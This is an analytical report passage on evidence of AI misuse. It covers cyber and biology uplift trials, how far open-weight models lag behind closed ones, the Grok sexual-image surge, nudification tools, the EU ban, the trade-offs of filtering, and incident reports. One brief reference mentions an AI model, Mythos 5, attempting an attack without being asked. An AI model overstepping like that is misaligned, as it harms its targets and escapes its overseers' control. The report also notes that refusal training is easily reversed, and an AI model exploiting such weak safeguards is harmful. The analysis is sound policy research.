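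Almost none of the human participants had solved the harder challenges in the eight hours they were given. The researchers' instructions to the agents contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and a person only had to step in when a process got stuck. The researchers didn't randomly assign novices to use the agents, so this wasn't an uplift trial. But a control group would add little when nearly all people fail and an agent succeeds every time. Nobody has tested whether novices could install and start the program, a step RAND thinks some would still find daunting.

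The size of the change is less surprising if we consider how errors accumulate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has ten steps. At each step a chatbot gives the right advice 95% of the time, and a novice carries out right advice correctly 75% of the time. If every step has to work, the chance of success is:

(0.95 × 0.75)¹⁰ ≈ 3%

Perfect advice would raise the novice's chance of completing all ten steps only to 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, because the novice would still make mistakes. An agent that carries out the steps itself, with the chatbot's 95% success rate on each, would complete all ten 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. The agent can also notice an error and try again, which raises its chances further. A model that barely helps people as an adviser can therefore be very capable when it acts alone.

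The uplift a chatbot provides depends on the user's skill, so researchers have to test different kinds of people. When an agent does nearly all the work, a beginner and a technician who give it the same task should get much the same result. Uplift then depends on whether a person has such an agent and whether it carries out the request. Committing a crime this way takes almost no skill, but the moral burden and the risk of punishment remain.

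The challenges were easier than a real attack in that nobody was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may also be helping defenders, and that future tests should include people who can detect and respond to an attack. They also saw one model save time and money by using progress that another had already made on a target, so some of the reported costs may be too low. The experiment shows that attackers' lack of skill no longer protects a neglected computer with known weaknesses as well as it did in 2025, but it can't show how often criminals succeed with agents, which would require records of actual attacks.

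Biology has changed less, because an agent needs equipment to do physical work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that agents can increasingly do some biological design work by themselves, which gives more people access to specialised design tools. *LabApprentice* (2026) describes experiments in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a laboratory robot and its instruments, although the researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench.

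A robot could remove some of the manual errors that beginners make. The main obstacle would then be getting access to the robot, the supplies and a place to work. Access may be easier to control than knowledge, because companies that sell equipment or run automated laboratories can check who their customers are. Hong and colleagues' trial can't show how well such checks work, because participants received everything they needed.

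### How quickly a trial goes out of date

When RAND published its first cyber report on 28 May 2026, publicly available agents could already solve the challenges that had defeated the study's participants. The findings still applied to people using 2025 chatbots, but they greatly understated what a novice could do by the time of publication.

The virus trial had a similar problem. METR says that companies released four new frontier models during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published the results about six months after the last session. They mention newer biology systems that make fewer mistakes in analysing sequences, which was one of the participants' main difficulties. A repeat with current models could produce a different result, though better advice on sequences would not by itself improve participants' manual skill in the lab.

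Other things change besides the models. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees said that baselines shift and that people's skill at using AI changes. A participant who never thought of uploading a photograph in 2025 might do so without hesitation a year later, and would then get more out of the same model.

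The control group is also becoming harder to define. Ordinary search engines now answer questions with AI, so researchers have to block those answers to create an "internet only" group. Even in Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 people in that group admitted using AI occasionally, although excluding them didn't change the conclusions. As fewer people search without AI, this comparison will become a less useful measure of what a new model adds to what a criminal already has. Researchers could compare the new model with an older one instead, but they would have to add up the gains across releases.

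The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, or 55 in each of two equal groups. If 6% of a group that size succeeds, that is about three people, too few for a precise estimate. Larger trials would be more precise, but they cost more and take longer to recruit for, so the model being tested may be obsolete by the time they finish. A rough answer about a current model may be more useful than a precise one about an obsolete model. One remedy is to choose tasks that some beginners can complete and to record how far the others get.

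METR proposes running detailed trials about every six months, with quicker automated tests in between. The virus trial cost $1.9 million, but METR thinks the shortage of people able to organise such work is a bigger obstacle than money. It also says companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to build.

This schedule suits hosted models, because the provider can still tighten safeguards after a worrying result. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to come before release.

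## Comparing models with strong, weak and no safeguards

A provider that tightens the safeguards on a hosted model prevents harm only if the people it turns away don't get the same help somewhere else. In simplified form:

harmful results prevented = harmful requests × share refused × share of refused users who give up

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people ask a chat service for a fraudulent script and the service refuses 80% of them. The refusals prevent 400 scripts if half of those 800 people get one from another model, and none if all of them do. "Unfiltered" describes only how often a model refuses. How much those refusals matter also depends on what other models can do and how hard they are to use.

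### How often models comply

Open-weight models comply more often than hosted ones in some tests, but not in all. In Köbis and colleagues' die-roll study, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 cheated on request somewhat less often than the hosted models. In Wang's audit test, two open-weight models gave in to the auditor's boss almost every time, while the models from OpenAI and Anthropic hardly ever did.

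Neither test involved a serious crime, and both compared models that differ in much more than their safeguards. To isolate the effect of a safeguard, researchers have to give the same model the same requests with and without that safeguard. Köbis and colleagues did this on a small scale when they added a ban on misreporting, which changed the models' behaviour but not their capabilities.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open-weight models on computer attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this didn't stop the tests. In RAND's trial, by contrast, hosted chatbots refused requests from many of the participants. The comparison is rough, because RAND counted the people who were refused, while AISI was testing ability rather than refusals.

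Models with their refusals removed can be expected to attempt almost anything. According to AISI, people who have a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily. The safeguards on the provider's servers don't cover downloaded copies either. An open-weight model's compliance rate on the day of its release is therefore a poor guide to how later copies will behave. The capabilities of those copies are more informative.

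### The months before open models catch up

AISI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which only their developers can run or license, in two kinds of cyber test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

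The other test was a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps and about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. Together the tests put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

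These figures rest on two models, and AISI regards the network test as the weaker evidence because it used fewer scenarios. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the real lag may be a little shorter. But the newest closed models are well ahead. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulated attack. AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

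The lag matters because it limits how long a hosted safeguard can keep an ability away from determined attackers. While only hosted models can carry out an attack, an attacker refused by one provider has to find another that allows it. Once an open-weight model can do the same, the attacker can download it, and no provider can cut off access. Defenders can use the months before then to repair their systems.

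Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 companies run software with a serious flaw, and that each month 15% of those still exposed repair it. About 522 companies would still be exposed after four months, and about 197 after ten. If the lag shrank from ten months to four, attackers with an open model would find more than two and a half times as many targets.

Attackers who wait may also pay less. A full run of the network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

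There is no such grace period for fake sexual images, because open models could already produce them when Kapoor and colleagues assessed the risk in early 2024. A hosted filter can therefore prevent harm only if many users won't bother to find another tool. In January 2026, a large social network provided an unplanned test of this.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X can address Grok in a public thread, and it replies there. xAI added image editing to Grok in December 2025. According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), someone who wanted a sexual fake of a real person previously had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private and publish it elsewhere. With Grok, they could do all of this by posting a single public reply to a woman's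 photograph on X.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. Many of the requests were to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually.

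Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used AI models to sort 525,000 of them and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a similar number. Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, after X introduced restrictions.

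| Who counted | Images from | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Early January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual poses or revealing clothing, including swimwear | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Up to 5 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

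The first row implies at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, and the second about three million sexualised images of all kinds in eleven. The second figure is higher largely because the CCDH also counted men and children. Neither count measures how many of the people shown had consented. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because so few cases were found, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

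On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users. According to Conger and colleagues, this greatly reduced the number of images. However, The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that non-subscribers could still edit pictures and digitally undress people. The following week X said that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction applied to Grok's separate app and website.

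### What the comparison can show

The difference between the 41% to 65% of early January and the 3% of February and March doesn't show that the restrictions stopped nearly all the abuse, because the counts used different criteria. The early counts classified pictures by what they showed, so they could include a woman who asked for a picture of herself on a beach. Fontana and colleagues counted a case only if the user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced it. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

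Even if the definitions were identical, other changes would complicate the comparison. By late January several governments were investigating, victims were protesting publicly and the novelty had probably worn off, so some users would have stopped without any new rule. The share could also have fallen while the total rose, or the reverse, and Fontana and colleagues sampled conversations without estimating how many images Grok made overall.

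The surge is poor evidence of what removing a filter does, because nobody is known to have removed one on 31 December. Weak safeguards allowed the surge, but publicity probably triggered it, since Musk's post drew attention to something Grok already did. The feature was so new, though, that its use might have grown quickly anyway.

Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January, Grok's public account largely ignored requests to dress women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, while the app and website continued to produce sexual images in private. Grok could presumably still generate bikini images, but X applied a rule against them to the public account and not to the app and website. This is good evidence that a filter can stop a particular kind of image without changing the model's abilities, and that a narrow filter leaves close substitutes available.

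The size of the surge suggests that convenience matters too. Tools for making sexual fakes had existed for years, and Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted at least 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days. The forum's videos were sexually explicit, while many of Grok's pictures showed swimwear, and nobody can count the fakes people make privately with other tools. Still, it is hard to explain why so many people suddenly asked Grok for such pictures in public if everyone who wanted them was already making them elsewhere.

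After the restrictions, the remaining abuse was concentrated among a few people. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases from 839 users, or 4.2% of those who had requested images. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of all cases. Closing their accounts would have prevented about 310 cases, provided they didn't open new ones. Account rules can target such repeat users in a way that a filter checking each request separately can't.

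Stopping new images also does not remove existing ones. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, a week after the first restriction.

### Nudification services and adapted models

Outside X, much of this material comes from unfiltered models. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual images. Over 41 days from late January 2026, they identified 24,105 such images and videos. A commercial detector attributed about 42% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and two thirds of the videos to the Wan model, both of which are open-weight.

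Wan's developers say they removed inappropriate content from its training data. Others can still train the model further on material they choose, and people have done so. Filtering the training data may delay misuse of an open-weight model, but it did not prevent misuse of Wan.

People also adapt image models to depict a particular person by training a small add-on file for the main model. Cui and colleagues followed links forum users had shared and found 4,216 adapted models still available. Their publishers described 1,451 of these as sexual, and 864 of the sexual ones depicted a specific individual, nearly always a famous woman. Cui and colleagues cite earlier research by Hawkins and colleagues, which found that 20 photographs of a person were enough to make such a model.

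Hosting companies take these models down, but with limited effect. Of the sexual models available through one archive, 63% had disappeared at least once from the site that first published them, yet people could still download them. Solaiman made the same point about a smaller case, the leaked Stable Diffusion weights.

Newer methods need only one photograph, which exposes people who aren't famous. Cui and colleagues estimate that 55.8% of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. They see this as a shift in who is targeted, but part of the difference must come from the choice of forum, because Mr. Deepfakes allowed only celebrities and the 4chan board has no such rule. Their method of recognising celebrities was also wrong about 12% of the time in a check of 100 images, so the exact split is uncertain. Many ordinary people are clearly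 among the victims, though surveys better measure how many.

The forum also shows that not everyone who wants to misuse free models can do so on their own. Most users post a request and wait for one of a few skilled members to fulfil it, and the most productive member made 780 items. Few people would need to wait if running an open-weight model were as easy as asking Grok.

Nudification services let customers avoid this obstacle by using a website or app that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Gibson and colleagues examined 20 such websites. According to Cui and colleagues' summary, users needed no technical skill, and some services charged as little as $0.06 an image. Unlike a downloaded model, these services have an operator, a web address and usually a way of taking payments, all of which the authorities can try to target.

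### The European Union's ban

The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, has prohibited AI systems that make such images since 2 December 2026. The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

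The law bans a function and not a type of model. A provider may not put a system on the market in either of these cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate such material.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

A nudification app falls under the first case. The second can apply to a general-purpose image generator or chatbot, but only if its safeguards are inadequate. The law also forbids those who deploy a system from using it to make this material, regardless of how good the provider's safeguards are.

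The two cases resemble the two sides of the philosophical dispute over unintended harm. The first is close to Van de Poel and Kroes's view, since it depends on what somebody designed the system to do. The second is closer to Klenk and Tollon's view that likely effects are enough, although the law lets a provider avoid liability by taking precautions. Legislators could set the provider's duties without deciding whether an image model embodies a value.

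*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which explain the law's reasoning, state that companies may still develop the underlying technical abilities. They list acceptable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters and ways for people to report abuse. They also exclude from the ban partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, so it would seem not to cover many of the bikini pictures that caused the outcry over Grok, however much they distressed the women in them.

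While the law was being negotiated, AlgorithmWatch (2026), an organisation that monitors automated systems, warned that it could go too far for open-source AI. It argued that providers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The final text partly addresses this concern. It disregards results that require significant technical modification, and under the recitals, the corrections a provider must make after misuse should be reasonable for the way it released the system. The threshold for significant modification will matter a great deal for models like Wan. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

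Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, Euronews (2026) reported when negotiators agreed on the rules. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though one day is too short to judge a law. Small operators outside Europe may ignore the fines, which helps explain why the Commission has also turned to companies that such apps depend on. It asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep these apps off their platforms, Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*.

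### The case against filtering

Filters also block content that people have good reasons to want. *Seeing Seeds Beyond Weeds* (Stapleton, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to make ChatGPT play a suicidal person so that volunteers could practise supporting someone in a crisis. ChatGPT's refusals and vague answers got in the way, because this training has to include frank talk about suicide. The lead author, who has suicidal thoughts, objected that the filter treated people with such thoughts only as potential victims, not as people who might design something useful.

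That example is from 2023, and current models may handle such requests better. But they still often can't distinguish users whom a response would help from users it would harm. For example, a role-play that trains a volunteer could be dangerous for someone who is alone and in despair.

The rarer abuse is, the more legitimate requests a filter blocks for each abusive one. The program that Fontana and colleagues used to search for abusive Grok conversations flagged 2,643 out of about 50,000, but a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526. As a filter, it would have wrongly blocked around 1,100 conversations, or 2.3% of those not confirmed as abusive. That might be acceptable if it stopped 1,500 abusive images. But if only one request in 10,000 were abusive, a filter with the same error rate would block about 230 harmless requests for each abusive one.

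Fontana and colleagues built their program to miss as little as possible and relied on people to correct it, so a purpose-built filter could be more precise. Providers can also respond to a doubtful request with something milder than a refusal, such as a warning or a check by a second program. Many false alarms may be worth it to prevent rare and very serious harms, such as help with a biological weapon, but they are not worth it to prevent rude jokes.

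Another objection is that private companies end up setting moral limits for everyone. Stapleton and colleagues compare Midjourney's rules for generating images with OpenAI's in 2023, when an Instagram account was using Midjourney to make drag images of American politicians who opposed gay and transgender rights. Midjourney's rules allowed this, but OpenAI's prohibited images of public figures. Such a prohibition takes a tool away from satirists and protects people in power, even though it looks neutral because it treats all politicians alike. Mitra and colleagues add that when a few companies control a technology, an autocratic government can pressure them and use that control for its own ends.

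This is a strong argument against letting companies decide alone, but a weaker one against having limits. Dropping the ban on public figures would have helped the satirist, but also anyone who wanted to fake a candidate's arrest. The EU's ban is one alternative, in which elected legislators chose a narrow category of material, published the definition and made consent the test. Companies still have to turn the rule into software, and to avoid fines they may block more than the law requires.

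Restricting open weights also has drawbacks. AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from dangerous open models, but it also lists the benefits of open models. People can run them without sending data to a company, adapt them to special tasks and rely on them not to change suddenly. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. If only a few developers could examine their models' internals, outsiders would have to accept more of their safety claims without checking them.

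Most of these benefits don't depend on releasing the most dangerous abilities. A blind person who wants private letters read aloud doesn't need a model that can break into company networks. Developers can also give vetted researchers access to a less restricted version, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. Stapleton and colleagues similarly suggest that companies license versions with different filters for different purposes. The drawback is that somebody has to do the vetting, and a university laboratory will qualify more easily than an amateur or a critic of the company.

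The most practical objection is that refused users will go elsewhere, perhaps to a service that keeps no logs and doesn't try to stop them. Fontana and colleagues cite some evidence for this, a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) which found that a new American regulation did not reduce activity on three forums where people make sexual fakes. If a strict provider loses such users to a careless one, it may prevent no harm and lose its chance to detect them.

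But people on specialised forums already know where to find the tools and are often used to using them. They are the users least likely to give up, so their persistence is a poor guide to what someone would do if they saw a joke on X, typed one line under a colleague's photograph and got a refusal.

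## What incident collections and provider reports record

Experiments test what people could do with a model, but to find out what people have done, researchers depend on news reports, the logs of companies that run models, and the agencies that help victims of attacks.

### The first 191 cases

Marchal and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, assembled an early collection of incidents that serves as a baseline. They found reports with a program that monitors millions of websites and social media posts, and by searching news sites and blogs by hand. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, 191 cases remained from January 2023 to March 2024. Two researchers independently read each report and identified the tactics, then resolved disagreements by discussion. They also recorded people's goals, which they sometimes had to guess from context.

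| Goal | Share | Most common tactics (times recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 27% | Impersonating real people (20), faking evidence (14) |
| Making money from products or services | 21% | Producing content in bulk (14), sexual images without consent (11) |
| Fraud | 18% | Impersonating real people (22), producing content in bulk (7) |
| Research | 15% | Manipulating a model's instructions (11) |
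| Harassment | 6% | Sexual images without consent (8), sexual images of children (4) |

These percentages are shares of 249 recorded uses of a tactic, although Marchal and colleagues describe them as shares of cases. A fraud that combined two tactics therefore counts twice.

In nearly nine out of ten cases, people misused a model's capabilities, and in the rest they attacked the model itself. Nearly all of those attacks were research demonstrations. Most of the misuse took little technical skill. For example, high school students generated nude pictures of classmates, and consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff used a model to invent favourable news stories for her campaign website. Marchal and colleagues point out that impersonation, forgery and fake personas are older than generative models, and they argue that the models changed how much such deceptions cost and who can attempt them.

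The finding about skill may partly reflect how the researchers collected the cases. Skilled people are better at hiding what they do, and the researchers acknowledge that covert operations probably went underreported.

The fraud figures also conflict with the phishing experiments, in which models mainly increased the number of emails. In the collection, fraudsters impersonated real people three times as often as they produced content in bulk. A likely reason is that a journalist can recognise a fake celebrity in an advertisement, while hardly anyone can tell whether a model wrote a phishing email.

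### Newer collections

Several public databases record AI incidents of all kinds, not just misuse. They include the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The online record AI Hacking Incidents is narrower. The share of its cases in which AI did some of the attack work nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic has studied a larger set of cases from its own logs. It analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The account holders used AI at every stage of an attack, from scouting the target to doing the final damage. About two thirds used it to make attack tools such as malware.

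Cyberattacks accounted for only three of the 249 tactics in the 2023–24 collection. Comparing that collection with Anthropic's data can't establish that cyberattacks were rare then and are common now, because Anthropic selected accounts for this kind of activity, while Marchal and colleagues searched the press for misuse of every kind. A company can also see a user writing malware long before a journalist hears of an attack.

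### A video call that cost $25 million

One of the 191 cases was a fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024 a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The message asked for a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing.

The fraudsters then got the employee to join a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee recognised the colleagues' faces and voices, and the call overcame the employee's doubts. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, worth about $25 million in total, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

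People still had to choose the target, find recordings of the staff, open the bank accounts and move the money. The gang used the model to impersonate several people the victim knew, which no hired actor could have done.

The employee was suspicious of the written message until the video call. Without the model, the gang might have found another way to persuade the employee, since criminals posed as company bosses by email long before they could fake a video call. But this fraud seems to have depended on the fake faces and voices.

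The need for bank accounts to receive stolen money can limit small scams, but five accounts are a trivial expense in a theft of $25 million. A rule that staff must phone a known number before making any large payment would have been a more effective obstacle. The employee was right to want better evidence than an email, and until recently a video call with familiar colleagues would have been excellent evidence.

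### Two influence campaigns

OpenAI regularly publishes reports on accounts it has banned. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one covert propaganda campaign from Russia and another from Iran.

The Russians targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They appear to have controlled a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The centre employed people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians and who seem to have produced most of its original content.

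Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

In May 2026, during protests against the Bolivian government, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

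The operators did much of the other work themselves. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how they posed as government officials, planted false stories in real news outlets and tricked schools into holding events they could use as propaganda against Ukraine.

The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and used their names to offer editors articles about the war between the United States and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and help write the pitches. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The operators also used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

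OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few get more than a 2. It gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5, its highest rating so far, because fact-checkers and governments had responded to the false claims. An official denial shows that a rumour spread widely enough to worry officials, but not how many people believed it. Some of what OpenAI knows about the Russian campaign comes from the operators' reports to their superior, whom they had good reason to impress.

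OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found no significant increase in the operations' audiences from using OpenAI's services. According to KQED, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, said at the time that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem of getting the material in front of people in a credible way.

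The operators of the 2026 campaigns solved that problem with a plausible institute, unwitting employees and editors willing to publish writers they didn't know. The mass-produced comments relied most heavily on generated text and got little attention. OpenAI says both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before generative AI, with some of the work made easier. The high ratings are therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT made the propaganda more effective. ChatGPT may have saved the operators time they could spend on deceiving schools and editors.

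### What Anthropic and Google report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission.

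The cases include a Russia-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concludes in its report that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals.

Case studies can't support a conclusion that broad. They can show that some lone criminals now carry out attacks that used to require a skilled team, but states can use the same models and have more staff, money and patience. The claim is more plausible for poorly defended targets, since RAND's agents solved all of its practice challenges without expert help.

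Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Their safeguards may explain this, but there are other possible reasons. Access to Mythos 5 is by invitation only, criminals may have found cheaper models good enough, and Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects.

Some cases are better evidence of what people want to do than of what they can do. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reports that somebody asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. The request is alarming, but carrying out the work would also have required a laboratory and the skill to work in one.

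Google reports a similar change in cyberattacks. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from its security company Mandiant, describes how attackers moved in 2026 from asking chatbots for advice to having AI agents run several stages of an attack. According to the headline of Townsend (2026), Google warns that AI is giving attackers with fewer resources "nation-state-level reach."

Google has an advantage in reporting misuse because Mandiant, its security subsidiary, draws on its own observations of attacks as well as on what users type into Google's products. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as of Gemini, Google's own model.

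### Faster and cheaper attacks

On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws at a time, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them.

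Three weeks later, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were using programs that let a model probe a network, learn from each failure and try again. Security testers had developed these programs to find weaknesses before criminals did. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined them with cheap open models, or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers.

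The NCSC found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and said the tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. But the tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. In minutes, they could find a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw.

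This account fits the idea of amplification well, because harm can increase without any new method. A burglar who could try every door in a city each night wouldn't need to pick locks. Many organisations had been safe mainly because nobody had bothered to look for their mistakes.

The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes largely automated attacks since at least October on organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), a presidential order requires American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

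The FBI didn't say which agencies the attackers targeted or who was responsible. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said only that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. People still choose the targets and supervise the tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). These attacks are therefore misuse, unlike the one Mythos 5 attempted without being asked.

Both agencies singled out Artex, a free testing tool that appeared in July 2026. Attackers were misusing it within weeks, and on 8 October it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible online between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared in the data after the tool had left GitHub. Some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total is not a count of attackers. But it does show that the tool kept spreading after the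 original was taken down, as did the image models that people had adapted for sexual fakes.

Neither agency published figures, so the size of the rise is unclear. Part of it may be a rise in visibility. The NCSC says the new tools are noisy and easy to detect, whereas an attacker who only asked a chatbot for advice in 2025 may have left no sign of it on the victim's computers. Still, the two agencies, Google and AI Hacking Incidents all describe more automated attacks in 2026. Some of them are probably describing the same incidents, but better detection is unlikely to explain the whole change.

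### What the models added

A model can add to harm by letting people make more attempts, making each attempt more convincing, or allowing people without a skill to do what once required it. It can also make a new kind of harmful act possible.

| Case | Main addition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and shops full of generated articles and books | Volume | People could already write bad guidebooks, but more slowly |
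| The Iranian campaign's comments | Volume | Each comment was easy to write by hand |
| Automated attacks seen by the NCSC | Volume | The tools found known weaknesses faster |
| The Iranian campaign's articles | Quality | ChatGPT improved long articles before editors saw them |
| The Arup call | Quality | Familiar faces made an old fraud convincing |
| Nude pictures of classmates | Skill | A convincing fake used to take practice with a photo editor |
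| Clips of voice actors reading out their own addresses | New kind of act | The abuse depends on copying the victim's voice |

Many cases belong in more than one row. For example, the sexualised images Grok generated in January 2026 involved both volume and skill, as do automated cyberattacks started by beginners.

New kinds of act are rare, and whether an act counts as new depends on how we describe it. In the last case, harassers cloned actors' voices and published recordings in which the actors seemed to reveal where they lived. Marchal and colleagues regard this as a new form of harassment, although harassers have long published their victims' addresses. The Arup fraud could likewise be described as a new crime, a meeting full of fake people, or as the familiar one of impersonating the boss.

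This supports the common observation that criminals mostly use models for familiar crimes, though the models may still do significant harm. The number of cases can be a poor measure of how much harm each kind of crime does. The Arup fraudsters, for example, took as much in one attack as 12,500 successful scams of $2,000 each would.

### Why the records are incomplete

Journalists write about famous victims, large sums and strange methods. A family that loses $3,000 to a cloned voice seldom makes the news. Marchal and colleagues also used English keywords in their manual search, so they probably missed many cases that only the non-English press reported.

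AI companies choose which accounts to investigate and which cases to publish, so the mix of cases in their reports may not match the mix of actual misuse. Of the seven named operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), four were covert influence campaigns and two were scams, but propagandists may not use ChatGPT twice as often as fraudsters do. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse".

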